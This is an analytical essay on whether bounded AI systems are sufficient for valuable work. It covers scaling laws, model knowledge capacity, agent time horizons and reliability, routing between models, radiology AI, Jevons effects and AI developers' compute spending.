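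Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that failures in simulated drives fell as training compute grew, roughly following a power law plus a constant. A drive failed if the car caused a collision, or if it went much further or much less far than the human driver had. The paper concludes that developers can begin to know "with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance.

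Baniodeh and colleagues warn, however, that their compute budgets, which spanned little more than a factor of 100, cover too short a range to establish a power law for driving performance. Their results therefore can't give a reliable estimate of the compute needed for a tenfold cut in failures. They also don't know whether the constant is a real limit on how predictable traffic is. They suspect that it comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and a simplified description of the scene. Their definition of failure also rewards driving like a person, so it doesn't measure crashes on real roads.

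The exponents Baniodeh and colleagues measured describe the best way to divide training compute (C) between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest this may be partly because driving takes more spatial reasoning and less stored knowledge, and partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes many examples to include enough unusual ones.

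Waymo combines scale with other methods to handle rare cases. It has moved from many small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to fewer, larger models that still specialise in driving. A separate AI system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. A specialised system most needs general knowledge in scenes far outside its usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, so for these the car also uses hints from a vision-language model that Waymo trained with Google's general model Gemini.

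Adding a separate check can improve reliability with far fewer resources than using a larger model. A checker that stops nine out of ten dangerous plans cuts dangerous errors tenfold. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, achieving the same reduction through a larger model would take about 5 million times the compute. The benefit shrinks if both systems fail in the same situations, which is likely when they share sensors and training data.

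Waymo has an interest in arguing that driving needs its approach. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that systems running directly from sensor data to steering commands could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that strict standards favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route for rivals such as Tesla and Wayve.

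### How much a model has to know

Some tasks need a large model because they require a lot of facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model of a given size can store. They invented people with random birth dates, employers and other details, trained models on written biographies of them, and calculated how much the models had learned. Because the details were random, a model couldn't guess them from general knowledge.

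One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. In experiments, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it presented each fact 100 times.

The invented biographies are a convenient way to see what this implies for size.

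| Fact | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **47.6** |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information for each extra person. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 24 parameters to store one person's details, excluding the name. A million people would take 24 million parameters, and all 8.2 billion living people would take about 195 billion. If training presented each fact only 100 times, the model would need about twice as many parameters.

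More training cannot lower that minimum size, but it is smaller than one might expect. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than that. The knowledge in a general education might therefore fit in a model that runs on a good laptop.

In practice, models fall short of 2 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was worthless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the site name on a web page, raised this to half. For someone building a small model for one job, cleaning and labelling the data could matter more than adding parameters.

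*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, including 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is over 140 times the model size that Allen-Zhu and Li consider enough for Wikipedia and textbooks. The two estimates use different methods and collections of facts, so the minimum model size needed to store real knowledge is much less certain than the figure for invented biographies.

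A system that can look facts up avoids most of this floor. The details of all 8.2 billion people take up about 390 billion bits, or 49 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with access to that file needs only enough parameters to interpret the question, find the right entry and use it in an answer. Waymo's cars do something similar with detailed maps, so the onboard computer can mainly process whatever is new or moving.

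Looking things up works less well when the user doesn't know what to look for. A doctor can quickly check the dose of a drug, but has to recognise a rare disease before looking it up. The facts that help someone notice a problem have to be in the model, or in a search system good enough to suggest them unprompted. Lookup also adds a delay, which is usually acceptable in a chatbot but not in a car that is about to brake.

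### Discoveries that keep getting harder

Open-ended search is the hardest case for the sufficiency argument, because each discovery leaves more to find. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the resources needed for further discoveries. In the model, an AI system produces candidate results, such as proofs or molecules, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The system keeps the accepted results, trains on them and tries again.

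They assume that some valid results are much easier to come across than others. If one ranks the results from easiest to hardest, the chance of producing the one at rank j is proportional to j^(−α), where α is greater than 1. After S attempts, the system has probably found the results whose chance is at least about 1 in S, which are roughly the first S^(1/α) on the list. Turning this around, the cost of finding D different results is

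Total cost ∝ D^α

and the cost of one further discovery is proportional to D^(α−1), so it rises as the easy results run out. If α is 2, finding ten times as many results costs 100 times as much, and the thousandth discovery costs ten times as much as the hundredth. If α is 1.2, finding ten times as many costs only 16 times as much. Avestimehr and colleagues don't measure α for any real field, so the model can't tell a laboratory what its next discovery will cost.

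The cost formula also assumes that at least a minimum share of the system's attempts are valid, and that the verifier accepts at least a minimum share of the valid ones. If either share shrinks towards zero as the work gets harder, costs can rise faster. The formula also assumes that the system keeps exploring. If it trains only on its own accepted results, it may keep repeating its early successes and never find others it could once have reached. Avestimehr and colleagues prevent this by tying the system to a fixed, broader source of ideas, such as the original pretrained model.

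A faulty verifier also causes the contamination trap, in which a growing share of newly accepted results are false as new discoveries become rarer. Suppose that half of all attempts are invalid, and the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of those while accepting everything valid. When 1% of attempts are new valid discoveries, about 5% of the newly accepted results are false. When only 0.01% are, about 83% of the newly accepted results are false, even though the verifier's error rate hasn't changed. Computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem, but in fields that rely on expert opinion or noisy experiments, the verifier has to improve along with the search.

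NOVA's formula describes repeated search in which the ranking of results from easy to hard stays roughly stable. Its biggest limitation for the present question is that a more capable model might change that ranking. OpenAI's chief scientist has linked lower pretraining loss to new mathematical results, which suggests that a better model can find results a weaker one would almost never produce. Buying a larger model may then be cheaper than running the old one a million more times. The formula also counts every discovery equally, though the thousandth theorem may be worth more than all the earlier ones together.

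## Whether valuable work can be divided into bounded tasks

Few jobs consist of a single task. The staff of a dental practice book appointments, read X-rays, fill teeth, calm frightened patients and bill insurers. If a job can be divided into separate tasks like these, many modest systems could do it together, as Drexler expected AI services to do. Otherwise, a person or system with broad ability has to coordinate the whole job, and may have to be much more capable than any single task requires.

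### How errors build up

If one mistake would ruin a 100-step job, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the job 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. To complete a job with ten times as many steps as reliably, a system has to make about a tenth as many mistakes per step.

Checking can achieve the same thing without a better system. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a check catches nine out of ten mistakes, and the system retries each failed step it catches once, about 0.11% of steps still go wrong. The 100-step job then succeeds about 90% of the time. This takes 100 checks and roughly one repeated step.

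The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong if the system failed because it can't do the step. It also assumes that a mistake is visible at the step where it happens. Software can instantly detect a missing date on an invoice. But if an agent misunderstands at the start what the customer wants, every later step may pass its check even though the result will be useless.

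### How long an agent can work reliably

METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent itself may finish much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

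A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised usually needs it to succeed far more than half the time. Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the tasks must then be. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 54-hour task 25% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks of about 23 minutes.

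Ord's model probably doesn't hold. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task, and Hamilton (2026) found that it fell for every model tested. In this formula, for a task of length t and a time horizon T,

Success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's original model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value of k for AI agents at about 0.6. The two versions give very different results for a 27-hour horizon.

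| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

With the falling rate, the agent would do better on very long tasks, completing a 54-hour task 35% of the time instead of 25%, but it would be less reliable on short ones.

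The figures in both columns are uncertain. METR fits its data with a third curve, which Hamilton found matches about as well as his own. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's, which here would mean nearly half an hour. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain". Distinguishing the curves would take many easy tasks, because failures on them are rare. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks at failure rates of around one in 10,000. The value of 0.6 also comes from models tested by early 2026 and may not fit newer ones.

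For the people in METR's data, k was about 0.37, so their failure rate fell faster than the agents' did, perhaps because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Hamilton found that more capable models had lower failure rates overall but no clear tendency towards a lower k, though he warns against reading much into such limited data. The average failure rate could also fall even if no agent ever recovered from a mistake. If some tasks are easier per hour than others, the hard ones cause most of the early failures, and the tasks still in progress are increasingly the easy ones.

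The shape of the curve affects whether dividing the work helps. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour job that could instead be cut into 27 one-hour parts, with a fresh agent for each. The last two rows below assume a perfect check that allows one more attempt after a failure.

| How the agents do the job | Success, constant failure rate | Success, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
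|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 50% | 50% |
| 27 agents, no checks | 50% | 7% |
| One agent, with a check at the end | 75% | 75% |
| 27 agents, with a check after each part | 98% | 80% |

On either assumption, dividing the job without checks gains nothing. If the failure rate falls, dividing the job does serious harm, because each new agent starts again at the riskiest point. The 7% figure comes from applying the formula literally, and would be too low if the falling rate came only from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. But in that case second attempts would also help less, because a hard part would still be hard. Dividing a job helps because the pieces can be inspected, so its value depends on whether anyone can tell that a piece is right before the rest is finished.

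### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks such as METR's consist of tasks that somebody has already defined. OpenAI's internal data instead cover pieces of actual work that researchers handed to its agents. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 the agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They also completed 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

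That is a smaller decline with length than a constant failure rate would produce. If the longer tasks are about twice as long, Ord's original model predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or 21%. The higher figure fits a falling failure rate, but researchers might also be delegating only the long tasks that look easy.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. The figures below come from OpenAI's summary, with further results from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

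| Work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure may overlap with the more specific tasks, but agents in one company were still about three times as successful at one part of the job as at another. Writing code to serve a model is as clearly bounded as monitoring a training run, since the code has to work within known limits on speed and memory. But writing that code is harder, so even a company that had divided its research perfectly would need something more capable than these agents to do it.

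The success rates probably make the agents look somewhat better than they are. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes.

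People also still did most of the work of integrating the research. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Infobae reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas much longer.

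### Why workplace horizons are shorter

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from scores on a general capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

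Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Someone who knows the code well might finish it much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. If it accounts for the full factor of ten, gaps of about 3.3-fold and fourfold remain.

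His comparison has other weaknesses. The longer horizons are extrapolations from an index, and the OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. He also compares horizons at 80% success, where a small difference in the success rate can mean a large difference in task length. These weaknesses don't vindicate the forecasts he criticises, but they make "33 times" a poor measure of how much worse agents do at real work.

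The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between test tasks and jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR had acknowledged in its original paper: a program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Goals can change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether it went well, so such work often lacks what this report calls a stated result.

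The long end of METR's scale was also uncertain because METR had estimated most of the task times there. In the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had done only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Lee reports that the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task can't establish a general weakness in judgement, but designing a test is close to a coordinator's daily work, since both involve deciding what would count as a good result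 before anyone has produced one.

However, an agent can be unreliable and still be useful to someone who can check its work. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In a separate survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These researchers use their own broad ability to combine the separate pieces of work.

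### What longer tasks cost

Longer tasks cost more because the agent writes more tokens, and each failed attempt adds to the cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's charts of performance against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. For some models working near the limit of their ability, the cost approached or exceeded that of a human engineer. His estimates are rough because he read the numbers off charts, but they are a reason to consider what agents cost as well as the length of the tasks they can complete.

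OpenAI's figures allow another rough estimate. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and researchers ran 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an agent cost about $53 for each hour it ran. That is well below an engineer's hourly pay, but an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

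In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a way to compare people and agents fairly. It is the budget at which an agent and a person improve something by the same amount. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, where a 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500 of human labour.

The horizons for the six agents ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would produce a speed-up of around 4%, while the best agent achieved about 1.5% on a similar budget. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and find those quickly, so spending more mostly makes them repeat earlier searches.

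Many small pieces of agent work may not add up to a large project. If an agent beats a person at a $1,000 task, running it ten times won't necessarily match what the person would do with $10,000, because the later improvements may be of a kind the agent can't find.

The test was small, and METR lists good reasons for caution. The human estimate rests largely on interviews with two prolific contributors. Experiments made up around 70–90% of most agents' costs, because METR gave the agents continuous access to a lot of hardware and they probably wasted much of it. METR thinks a set-up that used hardware more efficiently would cost far less without changing the maximum speed-up much. METR also tested agents working alone, although a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

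### Sending hard cases to a larger model

A company can also divide work by difficulty, giving every case to a small model first and sending the hard ones on to a large model. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per case and the large one costs 20. If the small model sends on 20% of cases, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, a quarter of the cost of using the large model for everything. If it sends on 60%, the average is 13 units. This saves money as long as the small model sends on fewer than 95% of cases.

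This leaves out the cases that the small model gets wrong without noticing. Suppose it passes 20% of support messages to the large model and misroutes 5% of the rest, while the large model misroutes 2% of any messages it receives. Out of 1,000 messages, the small model makes 40 mistakes and the large one makes 4. The large model alone would have made 20, so using both adds 24 mistakes.

If a large-model call costs one cent, the company saves $7.50 per thousand messages, or about 31 cents for each extra mistake. A missent message that wastes a minute of an employee's time could easily cost more than that. The company might do better with a more cautious rule that sends 60% of messages to the large model. If the small model then makes mistakes on only 2% of the easy messages it keeps, the company saves 35% and the total number of mistakes stays at 20.

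The value of a cheap model therefore depends on how well people or software can identify the tasks it can't do. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training programs called routers to choose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B based only on the question. The training data were mainly people's votes on which of two chatbots had given the better answer.

On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the best of these routers kept 95% of GPT-4's score while sending it 26% of the questions. Choosing at random would have required sending about half. Mixtral alone got about nine tenths of GPT-4's score, though, so sending it questions could lower the score only a little. On the MMLU exam, the routers did no better than choosing at random until the researchers added similar exam questions to the training data. Even then, the best router had to send 54% of questions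 to GPT-4 to keep 95% of its score.

Both models are now old, but the difference between the two tests shows that a router needs examples of the work it will sort, though it doesn't need to be large. A high average score can also hide its worst decisions.

### Radiology

Radiologists have had more time than most professionals to find out what narrow AI systems can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Reading scans looked ideal for AI because the input is an image, the output is a finding, and hospitals hold millions of past examples.

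Developers have built narrow AI systems for radiology. Deena Mousa (2025), writing in the magazine *Works in Progress*, counted more than 700 radiology models that American regulators had cleared, about three quarters of all cleared medical AI devices. Yet American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

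Mousa gives several reasons. Many models do worse on scans from a new hospital than on the scans their developers used for testing, and most detect only particular conditions that are common in their training data. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software work without a doctor. Reading images is also a minority of the job, taking up 36% of radiologists' time in a study that followed them at three hospitals in 2012. Much of the rest went to supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors.

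If software did all the reading, 64% of radiologists' work would remain. A hospital could handle the same number of scans with about a third fewer radiologists, but if the number of scans grew by 56%, it would need as many as before.

Combining narrow systems also compounds their errors. Suppose a hospital runs 20 detectors on each scan, one for each of 20 diseases, and each correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If their mistakes are independent, all 20 will clear only 36% of healthy patients. The other 64% will get at least one false alarm, and someone who understands the whole scan has to decide which alarms to ignore. Adding more detectors increases that share unless each one also becomes more accurate.

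Narrow AI has worked better where hospitals used it to decide how much human attention each case should get. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a group in which AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported 44% fewer readings in the AI group and 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

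Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always an improvement. It mattered more whether the lighter procedure missed dangerous ones. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so halving the human reading for most scans had not led to more missed cancers.

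MASAI is good evidence that a bounded system can take over a large share of a bounded task. Screening suits such a system unusually well because every patient has the same type of scan, the question is always whether there might be cancer, and most scans are normal. A radiologist still read every image and called women back for further tests when something looked wrong. An emergency department sends its radiologists scans of every part of the body, often with a question as vague as "abdominal pain", so a system there first has to work out what to look for.

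## Whether sufficient systems would end the demand for larger ones

A hospital that is satisfied with its mammogram software does not need a larger system, but developers may build one anyway. The argument for bounded systems is about what useful work requires, so it can establish at most that AI systems need not keep growing. Whether they will stop growing depends on how much developers expect to earn from the next system and whether buyers choose smaller systems when those are enough.

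### Why developers might keep going

Rivalry could keep AI systems growing even if every existing one were good enough. Suppose two companies' systems both do a job adequately, and a government will give a $1 billion contract to whichever company's system scores higher. Each company gains by outspending the other, and together they could spend most of the $1 billion on a difference the government doesn't need. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call such rewards positional because they depend on rank. Two models may approach the same level of performance, but the one with more compute stays slightly ahead and keeps winning. Pilz and colleagues expect outsized rewards for the leading model in trading, law and entertainment, where models compete directly.

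In security, whether a system is sufficient depends on what attackers can do, so a bank's defences may be adequate only until attackers get a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, which gives defenders a reason to pay for the most capable models. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage even when defenders have the better model.

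Research is open-ended, and for AI companies the most valuable research may be on AI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Some buyers are also still waiting for a system that meets their standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

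### Jevons and the price of coal

Cheaper AI could also raise total use. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued, using coal as his example, that using a resource more efficiently tends to increase the total amount consumed. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work, but as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) recounts, that made steam power worthwhile in industries that had never used it, and England's coal consumption soared.

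Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is a constant e, and efficiency improves by a factor of k. If sellers pass on the whole saving, people buy k^e times as much work, and each unit of work needs 1/k as much of the resource, so

Total resource use ∝ k^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Resource use after a tenfold efficiency gain |
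|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| 1.5 | × 3.2 |

*Photons = Tokens* applies Jevons's argument to AI and asserts that each tenfold fall in the cost of tokens expands the market more than tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also calls the market a "Classic Jevons Paradox", because usage is growing faster than costs are falling. But usage might have grown even if costs had not fallen, as models improved and more people learned what they could do.

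Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Their preliminary short-run estimates were just above one, which they think leaves "limited scope" for Jevons effects. The long-run figure could be higher, since a company needs time to build a product around a cheap model. On present evidence, efficiency gains alone probably won't reduce AI's compute use, but there isn't yet proof that they greatly increase it.

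Even a strong Jevons effect wouldn't require larger models. If a million companies each started running a small message sorter, the world would need more chips, but no model would have to grow. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI even now.

### What buyers choose

Demirer and colleagues offer some of the best evidence on buyers, although one of the four works at Microsoft, which sells access to models. They used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Models with published parameters cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage that *Tokens Aren't Fungible* quotes. Many buyers therefore paid about ten times as much, either for something the intelligence measure missed, perhaps reliability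 or support, or out of habit.

Buyers also switch to better models as prices fall. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in a later version of the study that the price of a given level of intelligence had dropped roughly a thousandfold. A German newsletter, *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes their finding that firms used the savings to buy better models. The token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. This is evidence that many customers still valued improvement. But a better model can be the same size as the one it replaces, so we can't infer the demand for larger models from these upgrades.

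How popular small models appear depends on the measure. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, found that small open models were losing share on OpenRouter's platform. Those data exclude companies that run small models on their own machines, but download counts include them. According to figures in *The ATOM Report* (2026), the ten most popular open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had about 650 million downloads combined, compared with 87 million for the top ten with 50 to 100 billion. A download may serve millions of requests or none, so these totals don't show which size is used more.

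Sellers can still charge a great deal for the best models. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices have not followed, because reasoning carries an average premium of 31.5 times.

### What builders spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

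Most of this money isn't spent on serving customers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware calculated the split from Anthropic's October prospectus.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Largest possible share spent on customers | 44% | 27% |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

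Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the 2026 compute total. At Anthropic, the share of compute used to serve customers fell while revenue rose fourteenfold, whereas a company that thought its models were good enough would presumably shift compute from research to customers. The share may have fallen partly because Anthropic was short of compute and had to turn demand away.

In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, almost all for computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Many of these contracts are hard to leave. An earlier draft of its prospectus covered $518 billion in commitments, and Anthropic said it either could not cancel about 80% of that or would owe it regardless of use, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports. One large exception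 is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic will soon be able to end with 90 days' notice.

These commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects demand for compute to keep growing. They are weaker evidence that it expects to build ever-larger models, since the same chips can run small ones, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it will allocate them. The plan also depends on revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If enough customers decided that last year's model was good enough, developers would find it much harder to pay for the next one.

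### Whether cheap models catch up

The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. Efficiency gains help both small and large developers, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that the leaders stay ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually make the lead too small to matter.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. One keeps its budget fixed, and the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. A scaling law like Chinchilla's then gives each model's loss:

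Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. With $1,000 buying about 10^20 FLOP at the start, the formula gives the following gaps.

| Years | Frontier budget as a multiple of the fixed one | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both models approach the same floor of 1.7. The last row is only a mathematical exercise, since the frontier developer would be spending over $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. If its budget grew more slowly, the gap would be smaller.

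The two accounts differ on whether performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues say that leaders keep their advantage "absent a ceiling on absolute performance", but accept that a ceiling lets others catch up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, which leaves almost no room for a leader to do better. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which can't fall below a floor. They acknowledge that their result may not hold for competitive games, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins, or for models that learn from something other than a fixed body of human text.

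Fogelson's group, which includes the three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, has since worked out exactly when the gap between the two developers disappears in the long run. It always does if the measure of performance has an upper limit. If the measure has no limit but grows smoothly, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly, rising by a fixed amount each time the number of digits in C doubles. The time horizon of AI agents has grown far faster than that.

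Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind always has half the leader's time horizon. Assuming a constant failure rate, the gap changes as follows while the leader's horizon grows from one hour to the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026.

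| Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Follower's success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| 27 hours | 13.5 hours | 97.5% | 95% |

The leader's advantage has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 2.5 for buyers with one-hour tasks, but it has grown from half an hour to 13.5 hours for buyers who want to delegate the longest possible project. Both accounts are therefore right about some buyers, and the argument for bounded systems is strongest for those whose tasks stay the same length.

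This is only a partial check, because the Chinese developers have large budgets and learn from American models. For developers with fixed budgets, the evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between the best model costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens and the best model overall was shrinking. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap was constant or growing.

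Their assumption that everyone shares the same algorithmic progress also looks doubtful in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February as before, and its methods are secret. Patel and Han found that public methods and data had improved the efficiency of small training runs by only 1.9-fold a year. If efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 2.8-fold at the frontier, the gap after ten years is 0.17 instead of 0.09, so cheap models still catch up, but much more slowly.

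### Forecasts based on compute

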